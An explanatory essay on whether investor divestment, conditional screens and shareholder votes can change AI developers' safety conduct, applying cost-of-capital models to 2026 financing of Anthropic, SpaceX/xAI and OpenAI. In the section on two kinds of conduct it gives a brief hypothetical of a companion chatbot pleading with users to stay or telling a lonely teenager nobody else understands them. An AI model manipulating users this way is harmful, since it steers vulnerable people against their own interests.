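# Can investor screening and divestment discipline AI developers' safety conduct?

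## Investor pressure and how AI developers are financed

Investor pressure is an attempt by owners or potential buyers of a company's securities to change how the company behaves. Securities are tradable claims on a company, such as shares, which give part-ownership and usually a vote, and bonds, which are loans the company must repay with interest. Churches, universities and pension funds have pressured companies operating in apartheid South Africa, tobacco makers, and producers of coal, oil and gas. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, became easier to pressure this way in 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

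### Exit, voice and the price of money

Screening means choosing investments by a non-financial rule, as when a pension fund bars tobacco makers from its portfolio. Many funds base such rules on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria. The design of the rule determines how a company can qualify. A cigarette maker can satisfy the pension fund only by leaving the cigarette business. If a fund bought only the carmakers with the best factory-safety records, any carmaker could qualify by improving its record enough. A fund that excluded a carmaker and promised to readmit it once injuries fell below a stated rate would be using a conditional screen.

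Divestment is the sale of securities that an investor already holds because of what the issuer does. For example, a university endowment divests when it sells its $10 million of shares in a coal miner because the company mines coal. Another fund might choose engagement, keeping its shares and writing to the miner's directors to ask them to close the dirtiest pit. If they ignore the letter, the fund might file a shareholder proposal, which is a resolution, usually advisory, that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Economists call divestment "exit" and engagement "voice".

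When an endowment sells $10 million of shares in a coal mining company, the buyer pays the endowment, and the company's cash balance does not change. The sale takes place in the secondary market, where investors trade existing securities among themselves. A company receives money from the sale of its securities only in the primary market, where it sells new ones.

Both Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold shares in the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees. The company sold all but 23.6 million of those shares and received about $91.6 billion. Existing shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds of nearly $2 billion. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and trades between investors since then have not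 changed how much cash Anthropic has.

A sale can still affect the company through its share price and its cost of capital, the return that investors require and that the company's projects must beat to be worth funding. Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $10 a share every year forever. If they require an 8% annual return, they will pay $10 ÷ 0.08, or $125, for a share. Now suppose many investors refuse to hold the shares, and the remaining buyers require 8.5% because they carry more of the risk, an increase of 50 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The price falls to $10 ÷ 0.085, or about $118. To raise $1 billion, the company must now issue about 8.5 million shares instead of 8 million, and a planned factory with an expected return of 8.2% is no longer worth funding.

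This changes conduct only under certain conditions, which are assumed in the arithmetic. Enough investors must stay away to raise the required return, and the company must want new money. A company that issues no shares loses less from a low share price, though it still loses something if it uses stock to pay staff or buy other companies. The penalty must also lift when the company behaves better. If investors shun the company whatever it does, it may shrink, but it has no financial reason to reform.

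Investors could alter a developer's conduct through its cost of capital, through votes and negotiation, or through reputation and politics. Shareholders can replace directors, pass resolutions, or attach terms to new money. Their votes have little force where insiders control the outcome. Anthropic's founders, for example, control the outcome on general matters through a single share with 50.1% of the votes, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A well-known university's public divestment might embarrass a company, put off recruits, or make it politically easier for legislators to regulate, even if the share price does not move. Each route can fail independently of the others, so each needs to be tested against its own evidence.

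### Two kinds of conduct

Safety conduct is what a developer does, at some sacrifice to itself, to reduce the harm its models might cause. It might hold back a finished model for two months because testers found it could help someone plan a biological attack. It might run risky experiments only on computers with no internet connection, let outside evaluators examine a model before release, or publish a test result that makes its product look bad.

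Some of these steps put a developer at a much greater disadvantage when its rivals do not take them too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public) to mean that Anthropic is willing to host embedded outside evaluators on its own, but will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that its central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. An investor who asks Anthropic to slow down is therefore asking it to give up something it has described as necessary for survival.

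A manipulative product holds or steers users against their own interests. A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, might answer "good night" with a plea to stay, or tell a lonely sixteen-year-old that nobody else understands them. Restraint reduces revenue from the start, because users who stay longer see more advertisements or keep paying for a subscription. The people harmed are customers, who can complain, leave and sue, whereas a severe failure of an advanced model could hurt people who never used it, and investors may have no earlier, smaller failure to learn from. A developer can also be careful about one of these risks and careless about the other. Investors' success in curbing manipulative chatbots would therefore not show that they can get a dangerous model withheld.

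### Where the money comes from

Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta, the parent of Facebook and Instagram, pay for AI mainly from the profits of older businesses, above all advertising. Alphabet reported net income of about $100 billion for 2024 and Meta about $62 billion. Neither needs to sell new shares to train a model, and both have spent years buying back their own. They also borrow. Meta, for example, sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Bondholders have no vote, but a company that wants to refinance a maturing bond has to go back to lenders. Cloud and data-center companies also borrow to build the computing capacity that developers rent, so companies other than the developer can owe part of the debt behind an AI model.

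SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, listed in June 2026, soon after merging with xAI, which makes the Grok models (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). It raised $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, and named rockets, satellites and computing power for AI as the uses of the money (Space Daily, *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The total reached $85.7 billion when the banks managing the sale took up an option on extra shares (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). Investors can't buy or avoid the AI part of SpaceX separately, so anyone who sells because of Grok also sells the rockets. Likewise, an investor who sells Alphabet or Meta because of its AI also sells Alphabet's search engine or Meta's social networks.

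Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no parent company or older business to fund it. It raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Its public offering in November initially raised $81.3 billion, which Inquisitr noted was more than the $75 billion SpaceX's had initially raised. The total rose to $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

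Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price to seven chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. The shares they bought carry no votes. Counting both sales, Anthropic itself took in about $117.6 billion before fees, more than a fifth of it from this group.

Investment from suppliers can make it harder for ethical investors to raise a developer's cost of capital. A pension fund earns only the return on its shares, but a chipmaker that invests in a developer may also profit from the chips the developer buys, so it can accept a lower return on the shares. If ethical investors stayed away, suppliers would plausibly fill some of the gap, at least while they had spare cash and chips to sell. Google's position is more complicated because it supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with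 it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still relies on private funding rounds. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It valued itself at $852 billion that month, and in June it filed confidentially for a listing (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*). By September it was seeking private money again. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

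OpenAI's funding round went badly. According to a Financial Times report of December 1, relayed in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026), OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion and was giving investors more time to commit. An earlier CNBC figure, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), was higher. OpenAI has also moved its planned listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

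The reported reasons for the reluctance are financial. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the same Financial Times report, lists OpenAI's opaque accounts and the speed of its spending. In September, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given them a month earlier. So large investors do sometimes withhold money from a leading AI developer, and the developer does lower its price in response. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's offering. This suggests a problem for any screen aimed at a single developer, since money that the developer fails to attract may go to its closest competitor.

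### Who needs new money

SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI raised about $400 billion between March and November 2026 through the share sales and private rounds described above. They differ widely in how much more they need, as the accounts of the two companies without a parent show.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New money from the sales and rounds described above, March to November 2026 | about $183 billion | about $133 billion | Anthropic; Deutscher |
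| Revenue in the third quarter | $16.8 billion | $50 billion a year, annualized (about $12.5 billion a quarter) | Mowshowitz; Deutscher |
| Operating loss in the latest quarter reported | about $567 million | about $13.5 billion | Faisal |
| Commitments to buy chips and computing | roughly $800 billion | more than $665 billion | Mowshowitz; Deutscher |

Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money when it listed. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The November proceeds bring its cash to close to $250 billion before fees. A quarterly operating loss is compatible with these figures because it covers a later period and probably includes pay in shares, which uses no cash.

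Anthropic could probably ignore a rise in its cost of capital for the next year or two. But its computing commitments are more than three times its cash. They presumably fall due over many years, and Anthropic expects revenue from customers to cover much of the cost. If revenue grew more slowly than planned, Anthropic would have to raise more money from investors, borrow or cut its computing orders.

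OpenAI is more exposed. The $11 billion it has secured is less than its operating loss for a single quarter, although that loss also includes pay in shares. Cash burn is a better guide, and The Information estimates, in a headline carried on Faisal's site, that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the $122 billion from March would last more than two and a half years if investors paid all of it in cash and spending did not grow, but spending is likely to grow, given the commitments in the table. OpenAI is counting on revenue growth to meet them, and has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. If sales fall well short of that, the company will depend heavily on the investors still willing to fund it, who could ask for a good deal in return.

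SpaceX falls in between. It has customers for launches and satellite internet and has just raised a very large sum, but it has to divide that money among AI and two other expensive businesses. Alphabet and Meta are the least exposed to investor pressure. They issue almost no new shares for investors to boycott, and a boycott of their bonds would have to be very broad to matter, because both companies could scale back share buybacks and pay for AI from profits.

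The type of financing also affects which investors can refuse to fund a developer. Companies negotiate private rounds with a few dozen large buyers, and a student campaign or small pension fund usually has no OpenAI shares to sell and no annual meeting to attend. Almost anyone can own shares in a listed company, but ordinary trades only move money between investors. A public offering is unusual because a broad range of investors decides whether the company receives cash. SpaceX and Anthropic have already gone public, so investors will have that choice again only if the companies issue more shares. OpenAI expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

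## Models of divestment and the cost of capital

An investor boycott raises a company's cost of capital only if the investors who still hold its shares demand a higher return than before. Economists' model estimates of this increase range from less than half a basis point to more than a percentage point, mainly because the models differ on how many investors refuse the shares and how readily the others buy them.

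### Why the remaining shareholders want a higher return

Suppose 100 equally rich investors each own 1% of a coal mining company, along with small stakes in hundreds of other companies. Twenty of them decide never to own coal stocks again. Somebody has to own their shares, so the other eighty each end up with 1.25% of the coal company and give up some of their other stocks in exchange. If a mine floods, each of the eighty now loses a quarter more than before. They will take on that extra risk only at a lower share price. The company's expected dividends haven't changed, so the lower price raises its cost of capital.

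The amount of the miner's stock that each remaining investor must hold grows faster than the boycott. If 10% of investors leave, each of the rest has to hold 11% more. If half leave, each must hold twice as much as before, and if 80% leave, five times as much. A small boycott therefore has very little effect, and each new recruit adds more when the boycott is already large.

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models this effect in an equilibrium where prices adjust until every share has a willing owner. Green investors refuse to own polluters, while other investors will own any company. If a polluter pays to clean up, green investors will buy its shares again. Suppose the boycott has lowered a polluter's market value by $30 million and cleaning up would cost $50 million. Its shareholders are better off not cleaning up. If more investors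 joined the boycott and the loss reached $60 million, the shareholders would gain by paying for the cleanup.

With inputs that the three economists considered realistic, no polluter reformed until green investors controlled more than 20% of all funds. The evidence they had in 2001 put the actual share at 10% at most. In their model, a boycott of that size lowers polluters' share prices but doesn't lead any of them to clean up.

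In *Climate Impact Investing*, a later model calibrated on US data, companies emit less when green investors hold a larger share of wealth or expect tighter climate regulation. Greater uncertainty about future climate risks weakens these investors' pressure on companies. Investors are probably at least as uncertain about severe risks from AI, which could weaken a boycott of AI developers in the same way.

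### A formula for the size of the effect

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2025) gives a simpler way to estimate the effect. Investors in its model like a high expected return and dislike variance, which measures how widely returns swing around their average. (Volatility, the more familiar measure, is its square root.) At first all investors are alike, and each owns an equal slice of the whole stock market. Then investors who control a share *g* of all capital refuse to own "dirty" stocks, which make up a share *V* of the market's value.

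The other investors control 1 − *g* of the capital and now have to own all the dirty stocks. The share of their portfolios in dirty stocks rises from *V* to *V* ÷ (1 − *g*), an increase of *V* × *g*/(1 − *g*). If dirty stocks are 27% of the market and 2% of capital abstains, that share rises from 27% to about 27.6%.

These investors already bore much of the risk in those extra shares, because dirty stocks mostly rise and fall with the clean stocks they gave up in exchange. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the two move together. It is 1 if they always move in step and 0 if their movements are unrelated. The fraction of the dirty stocks' variance that clean stocks can't account for is 1 − *ρ*², which is only about 13.5% at a correlation of 0.93.

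What investors charge for bearing this leftover risk depends on the market risk premium, the extra return they require for owning stocks instead of safe assets. Dividing the premium by the market's variance gives the price of one unit of variance, and multiplying by the dirty stocks' variance gives the price of theirs. Berk and van Binsbergen found that the two variances were about the same, so they cancel, which leaves:

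increase in cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × *V* × *g*/(1 − *g*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Strictly speaking, this is the amount the boycott adds to the difference between dirty and clean companies' cost of capital. The full expression also includes a change in how strongly each group's stocks move with the market, but Berk and van Binsbergen show that this change is small enough to ignore.

To estimate the effect, they used two stock indexes from the index company FTSE. They counted a US company as clean if it was in the FTSE4Good index, which selects companies for their environmental and social record, and as dirty if it was only in FTSE's general US index. Dirty companies made up 27% of the market's value, and their correlation with clean ones over five years was 0.93. About 2% of the money in mutual funds was in ESG funds. With a market risk premium of 6%, the formula gives 6% × 0.27 × 0.0204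 × 0.135, or 0.44 basis points. Shareholders who used to require a return of 8% would now require 8.0044%.

The boycott's effect on the cost of capital stays small under other reasonable inputs. The highest estimates of the share of ethical money, from the impact-investing industry's own groups, are around 33%, which gives an effect of 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen also tried a narrower definition of dirty stocks, covering only those that no socially conscious mutual fund held. These made up 18% of the market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest, which gives an effect of 0.79 basis points if investors with 2% of capital boycott them.

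Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. A smaller increase might be enough to stop some projects, but on the same inputs, even a quarter of a point would require more than half the market. If ethical investors owned 20%, the share above which polluters in Heinkel and colleagues' model begin to reform, the increase would be about 5.5 basis points, which would sway only a company that could reform very cheaply.

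Divestment has little effect on the cost of capital mainly because the returns on clean and dirty stocks are highly correlated. Large, varied portfolios of each are close substitutes, so ordinary investors will swap one for the other in return for a tiny discount. Van Binsbergen pointed out to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that any discount that does arise benefits the wrong people, because investors who don't care about the environment buy dirty stocks cheaply and earn more, while those who abstain earn less.

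Berk and van Binsbergen then tested for the effect in actual prices. They measured how the share prices of companies that joined or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021 moved in the quarter they did so, allowing for changes in FTSE's general index. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. If a one-percentage-point increase in the required return lowers a typical share price by about 25%, this gain corresponds to a fall of about one basis point in the cost of capital. They also found no clear difference in average returns between companies inside and outside the index.

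This is a weak test of the model. The largest fund that tracks the index, run by Vanguard, managed $12 billion in 2021, when the US stock market was worth about $50 trillion, so a company that joined the index gained a buyer for only a few hundredths of a percent of its shares. The price may have barely moved because investors easily substitute one stock for another, as the model assumes, or because so few shares were bought.

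### What the formula implies for AI developers

The same formula, with illustrative inputs, gives a rough figure for a boycott of AI. Suppose investors shun a broad group of AI developers and the companies that supply and finance them, which together make up 30% of the stock market. Suppose also that the group has a correlation of 0.85 with other stocks, a bit lower than in Berk and van Binsbergen's data because the companies are in similar businesses. If 10% of capital abstains, the group's cost of capital rises by 6% × 0.30 × 0.111 × 0.2775, or about 5.5 basis points. If half of all capital abstains, it rises by about 50 basis points.

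Estimating the effect of a boycott of one developer requires a longer version of the formula that includes variances. Berk and van Binsbergen's version omits them because a large portfolio of dirty stocks is about as volatile as the market. A single AI company may be far more volatile. If its volatility is three times the market's, its variance is nine times the market's, so the result must be multiplied by nine. For a developer this volatile that is worth 2% of the market, with a correlation of 0.6 and 10% of capital abstaining, the short formula gives less than one basis point and the corrected one gives about 8.

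To turn these figures into share prices, suppose a company's payouts grow at a constant rate. Its share price is next year's payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If the payout is $4 and the required return is four percentage points above growth, the share is worth $4 ÷ 0.04, or $100. If the required return rises by 5.5 basis points, the price falls 1.4%, to $4 ÷ 0.04055, or about $98.64.

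| Share of capital that abstains | AI group: cost of capital | AI group: share price | One developer: cost of capital | One developer: share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | +1 basis point | −0.3% | +1.4 basis points | −0.4% |
| 10% | +5.5 basis points | −1.4% | +8 basis points | −1.9% |
| 50% | +50 basis points | −11% | +69 basis points | −15% |

If Anthropic's shares matched the description of the single developer, a boycott by a tenth of all capital would have cost it about $1.7 billion of the $91.6 billion from its public offering, or roughly ten days' revenue. The company seems unlikely to hold back a valuable model for months to avoid that loss.

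The figure for a single developer may also be too high. It depends on how well other shares can replace the developer's, and rivals' shares are better replacements than the market as a whole. If a basket of rival AI stocks had a correlation of 0.8 with the developer, the increase would be closer to 4 basis points than 8. A boycott of the whole group would prevent ethical investors from using those replacements, but it would also require them to give up a much larger part of the market.

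A boycott by a tenth of all capital would also be very large. *g* includes only investors who refuse to hold the stocks in question, and much of today's ESG money is in funds that don't exclude AI stocks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the FTSE4Good index that Berk and van Binsbergen used as their list of clean stocks included Microsoft and Amazon, both of which have since invested in OpenAI. Unless ESG funds changed their rules, a boycott of the AI group would start with less than the 2% in the table's first row.

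### If other investors are slow to buy

The main objection to these small estimates is that they depend on other investors readily buying what divesters sell. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, every investor outside the boycott watches prices and buys more shares in the boycotted companies as soon as they become slightly cheaper, but many real investors don't. An index fund holds each company in proportion to its size and has no reason to buy more because an endowment has sold. A manager whose contract forbids straying far from an index can't buy much more either.

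Economists measure this reluctance with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors increase the amount they want to hold when the price falls by 1%. According to *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023), standard models imply an elasticity in the hundreds or higher for individual stocks, so selling even a large block of shares should hardly move the price. The studies reviewed in the paper found an elasticity of about 1, which means that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the share price by roughly 1%.

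Studies of how buying affects share prices have used events that made funds trade for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. When a stock joins an index, for example, the funds that track it have to buy. These studies found that buying 1% of a company's shares raised their price by between 0.3% and 2.5%. A study of money flowing in and out of mutual funds found 1.2%. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) reached a similar result from theory and evidence on how individual orders to buy and sell move prices. In that account, buying a dollar's worth of a company's stock raises its market value by roughly a dollar.

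Gabaix and Koijen's larger, better-known estimate is that moving $1 from bonds into stocks raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5. That figure doesn't apply to a boycott in which investors sell some stocks and buy others. But studies of broad categories, such as small or cheap stocks, also found price effects of around 5% for each 1% of shares bought. Investors can replace one AI company with another more easily than they can replace the whole industry, so a boycott of the industry might move prices more per share sold than a boycott of one company.

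There is also direct evidence on ethical funds. In *Flow-Driven ESG Returns*, van der Beck (2022) identified 551 sustainable mutual funds and found from institutions' trades that institutions were not very willing to swap green stocks for others. Extra demand for 1% of a green stock raised its price by 1.11%. Each dollar that moved from the general market into a typical sustainable portfolio added $0.40 to the value of green stocks. A revised version, *Flow Driven ESG Returns* (2023), estimated $0.70. The effect per dollar is smaller than the effect on one stock because sustainable funds own many of the same companies as everyone else, so part of each dollar buys what it would have bought anyway.

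Van der Beck also repeated the FTSE4Good test and found that the funds tracking the index didn't always buy the companies that joined it. When they bought heavily, prices rose significantly, by 0.87% to 1.69% for each 1% of shares bought. So Berk and van Binsbergen probably found a near-zero effect in large part because the funds bought so little. Their result shows that the index had little power over companies at its size in those years, but it is weak evidence that a large boycott would fail.

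*The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) models divestment with reluctant buyers. The model has 500 companies, and each year for ten years green investors sell their shares in the five dirtiest companies they still own. Passive investors hold the whole market throughout, so only active investors buy what the green investors sell. The size of the effect on stock prices therefore depends on the ratio of green to active investors.

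In the mild scenario, green investors own 5% of the market and active investors own half of the remainder. The cost of capital of the first companies divested rises by 1 to 2 basis points, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's result. In the severe scenario, green investors own 15% and active investors own a tenth of the remainder, or 8.5% of the market. Active investors now own less of the market than the green investors whose shares they have to buy, so the cost of capital rises by 18 to 24 basis points and share prices fall by 2.8% to 6.3%. If green investors' share doubles to 30%, the cost of capital rises by 41 to 49 basis points.

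It may be realistic to assume that only a tenth of the remaining investors are active, even though active funds manage almost half of all fund money, because many managers who call themselves active stay close to an index or trade rarely. Cheng and colleagues note that even with a tenth active, prices in their model move less than van der Beck measured, which suggests that the true share could be lower.

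Two of their other results matter for AI. First, when one boycotted company was much larger than the rest, its share price fell by 7.4% to 12.6%, about two to three times as much as in the main case, because active investors had to take on a large exposure to a single company. The leading AI developers are also very large. Second, the boycott had a greater effect when the boycotted companies shared a risk, which in the model was a costly transition away from fossil fuels. When that risk was large, the boycott raised the dirtiest companies' cost of capital by 93 to 136 basis points. AI developers also share risks, such as a collapse in demand for AI or a law that restricts the most capable models.

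Divestment affects the single developer above much more if few investors are willing to buy the shares. Suppose again that 10% of capital abstains, but that only a tenth of the remaining investors will buy more. Each of them has to absorb ten times as much as before, so the cost of capital rises by about 77 basis points instead of about 8, and the share price falls by 16% instead of 1.9%. The single-stock studies imply a smaller but comparable fall in price. If the boycotters sell 10% of the company's shares and each 1% sold lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by 10%. Both calculations extrapolate beyond the evidence, because the studies mostly covered trades much smaller than a tenth of a company.

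On an offering the size of Anthropic's, a discount of 10% to 16% would be $9 billion to $15 billion, and a company would give up quite a lot to avoid that. But imposing such a discount would take a tenth of the world's investment capital. With 2% of capital, the discount would be about 2% to 4%.

### How long the discount lasts

Defenders of the small estimates can accept the evidence on share prices but doubt that it matters for investment, because a fall in the share price isn't the same as an increase in the cost of capital. Suppose a boycott lowers a share from $100 to $90. If the price stays down permanently and the company's prospects are unchanged, buyers at $90 earn a higher return every year. With the required return four points above growth, as before, the cost of capital rises by 44 basis points, and the company should judge every new project against the higher figure. If the price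 is back to its old level after two years, buyers earn about five extra percentage points a year for those two years and nothing extra afterwards. A company that can wait two years before selling shares then has little reason to cancel a data center.

Some of the price effects that Gabaix and Koijen reviewed did fade. Prices took six to nine quarters to return to their old level after mutual funds' trades, and two to three years for broad categories of stocks. Companies that joined or left an index had different average returns for between one and five years. A boycott could last longer than this. Money that flows out of a mutual fund often flows back, whereas an endowment that divests from a company may stay away for decades, and in the simplest version of Gabaix and Koijen's model, a permanent change in demand changes the price permanently. But a longer boycott also gives new buyers more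 time to arrive. If a cheap AI stock offered an extra half a percentage point a year indefinitely, pension funds and wealthy families with no objection to AI would have good reason to buy it, even if they were slow to notice.

It is hard to tell from past returns how much of the effect lasts. While ethical money is flowing into green stocks, it pushes up their prices, and their owners earn high returns. Once the flow stops, the higher prices mean lower returns. Van der Beck (2023) estimated that such flows added 2.07% a year to ESG returns, and that without them ESG funds would not have beaten the market between 2017 and 2022. A researcher who looked only at those years might conclude from the high returns that green companies had a higher cost of capital, when the flows had lowered it.

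Differences in risk also make it hard to isolate a boycott's effect on returns. In the version of Cheng and colleagues' model with a large climate risk, expected returns differ greatly between clean and dirty companies, but the boycott accounts for only about a tenth of the difference. The rest is ordinary compensation for owning companies that a carbon tax could ruin. The high returns that some researchers have measured on tobacco and other shunned stocks could similarly reflect both the boycott and the risk of lawsuits.

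Even a temporary discount could matter to an AI developer that has to sell shares while the price is low, because it bears the whole cost even if the price recovers a year later. OpenAI may have little choice about when it sells, whereas Anthropic has enough cash to wait. A temporary discount would even make share buybacks cheaper for Alphabet and Meta.

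## Models of conditional funding and shareholder voting

A boycott gives a company a financial reason to reform only if investors will invest again once it does. How much reform a boycott can achieve depends on how much that renewed investment is worth to the company.

### When reform pays

A company that wants to maximize its market value will reform if:

value regained by reforming > present value of the profit given up

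If a boycott by a tenth of all capital costs a developer 1.4% of its value, as estimated above for AI companies as a group, a developer worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's valuation when it went public, would gain about $21 billion by winning those investors back.

A single delay would probably cost less than that. Suppose the developer's revenue is $17 billion a quarter, close to Anthropic's, and a new model would raise it by 20%. A two-month delay would forgo about $2.3 billion of revenue, perhaps half of it profit. But investors would presumably want the same care with later models. If the developer delays one model a year and the cost grows with its business, the lost profit is worth about $1.1 billion ÷ 0.04, or $28 billion, using the same four-point gap between required return and growth as before, which is more than the developer gains.

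Losing customers permanently could cost even more. The developer's $1.5 trillion valuation reflects all its future profits, so permanently losing 1.4% of them would cancel the whole gain. If delays reduced its market share from 30% to 29.5%, it would lose about 1.7% of its profits, or $25 billion of its value. Nobody can predict the effect of a delay that precisely, and managers who worry about rivals will tend to assume the worst.

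The result depends heavily on the size of the discount. If few other investors are willing to buy the boycotted shares, the discount could be closer to 16%, and regaining $240 billion would cover the cost of extensive safety measures. The cost of reform also varies. Dropping a companion chatbot that earns 1% of the developer's profits would cost about $15 billion, less than even the smaller gain. A company that sells only companion chatbots would have to give up much of its business, and removing any realistic discount would not make up for the loss.

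### Rewarding reform or excluding the industry

Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier's *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022) compares excluding a harmful industry with holding the companies in it that reform. Its model has one company, which is selling new shares to expand and does more harm as it grows. The manager can take a corrective action that removes part of the harm but lowers the company's value. Before the manager decides, a large responsible investor announces how many shares it will buy if the manager takes the action and how many if not. Ordinary investors, who dislike risk, hold the rest, so each share the responsible investor buys raises the price.

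The manager reforms if the investor promises to buy a large enough extra fraction of the company. Slightly rearranged, the condition is:

extra fraction bought ≥ cost of reform ÷ (*D* × *W*)

*D* is the discount ordinary investors would demand for bearing all the company's risk. *W* measures how much the share price matters to the manager, and equals 1 for a manager who cares only about today's price. For a manager who cares only about the company's long-run value, *W* depends on how much money the company is raising, because a higher price brings in more cash to invest.

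Suppose *D* is $100 billion and reform costs $10 billion. To persuade a manager who cares only about the share price, the investor has to buy 10% of the company. If the manager instead cares only about long-run value, and the company is issuing one new share for every five existing ones and expects to earn $1.20 on each dollar it invests, *W* falls to 0.2 and the investor has to buy half the company. Anthropic's share sales in November raised about 8% of its valuation. At the same rate of return, *W* would be about 0.09, and even buying the whole company wouldn't be enough. Alphabet and Meta issue almost no new shares for cash, so a conditional screen could influence them only through their managers' concern for the share price. Paying managers in shares tends to strengthen that concern.

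Readmission also has a drawback for the investor, because it helps a company grow while it still does harm. Suppose a company causes 100 units of harm, and exclusion would shrink it by 5%, leaving 95. If reform removes 30% of the harm and the company keeps its full size, 70 units remain, so rewarding reform is better. If reform removes only 3%, 97 remain and exclusion is better. Edmans and colleagues suggest that exclusion may suit controversial weapons, whose harm is hard to reduce, while fossil fuel companies can do more to reform, for example by developing clean energy.

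With AI, the choice between conditional screens and excluding every developer depends on a disputed technical question. An investor who believes that testing and containment remove much of the danger from advanced models should reward developers that do them well. One who believes that a more capable model is about as dangerous however carefully it is tested should exclude all developers, if exclusion can slow them down. Conditional screens look more suitable for companion chatbots, because a developer can still sell its chatbot after stopping it from pleading with users to stay.

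An investor who cares only about reducing harm may be unable to promise credibly to buy a company's shares if it reforms. Once the company has reformed, buying its shares would only help it expand, so the investor would rather not buy. The manager foresees this and doesn't reform. An investor who also wants profit will buy, because ordinary investors' dislike of risk keeps the shares cheap. In a newer version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues find that reform happens only when the investor's social concern is neither too weak nor too strong. A fund can partly solve the problem by writing the promise into its rules. Britain's financial regulator, for example, offers a label for funds that invest in "sustainability improvers", and has forced funds that departed from their stated strategy to give up their labels.

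The effect of better information is less clear. In the 2024 version of the model, investors who can't easily tell whether a company has reformed must offer a larger reward, so better disclosure makes a conditional screen cheaper. In the newer version, disclosure can also reduce managers' incentive to reform, because share prices then reflect the cost of reform more fully.

The 2024 version also adds a large trader who cares only about profit and buys half of whatever the responsible investor leaves. This weakens both strategies, but exclusion more, because exclusion leaves more shares for the trader to buy.

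### Why shareholders might vote for what they won't pay for

Shareholders who keep their shares can vote for a reform that none of them would finance alone. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic substance into the Ohio River rather than incinerate it. Incineration would have cost $19 million, and the pollution would do about $350 million of damage.

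If DuPont's shareholders had voted on incineration, an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have needed only a very slight concern for others to vote yes. This investor would have owned about one hundred-millionth of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them 19 cents, while leaving everyone else $331 million better off. The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million. It would have voted yes only if it valued a dollar for other people at more than about one cent of its own money.

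Let *h* be the harm that reform prevents, *d* its cost, *s* the fraction of the company an investor owns, and *λ* the weight the investor puts on other people's welfare, from 0 to 1. The investor votes for reform if:

*λ* × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*

For a tiny shareholder, *s* is almost zero, so the right side is too. A shareholder with any *λ* above zero then votes yes whenever *h* exceeds *d*, which is also when reform is good for society as a whole.

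Selling requires far more altruism than voting. In the model, companies switch to clean production until clean and dirty companies have the same share price. Clean companies earn less because they have paid for the cleanup, so an investor who holds only clean companies gives up some return. That loss roughly equals the cost of the extra cleanup caused by the investor's own divestment. Broccardo and colleagues show that nobody divests unless *λ* × *h* is at least three-quarters of *d*. With DuPont's figures, investors would have to be willing to give up 19 cents to provide others with about $4.70, whereas voters would only have to be willing to give up 19 cents to provide others with $331 million. A successful vote makes every shareholder pay, including those who voted no, much as a tax does.

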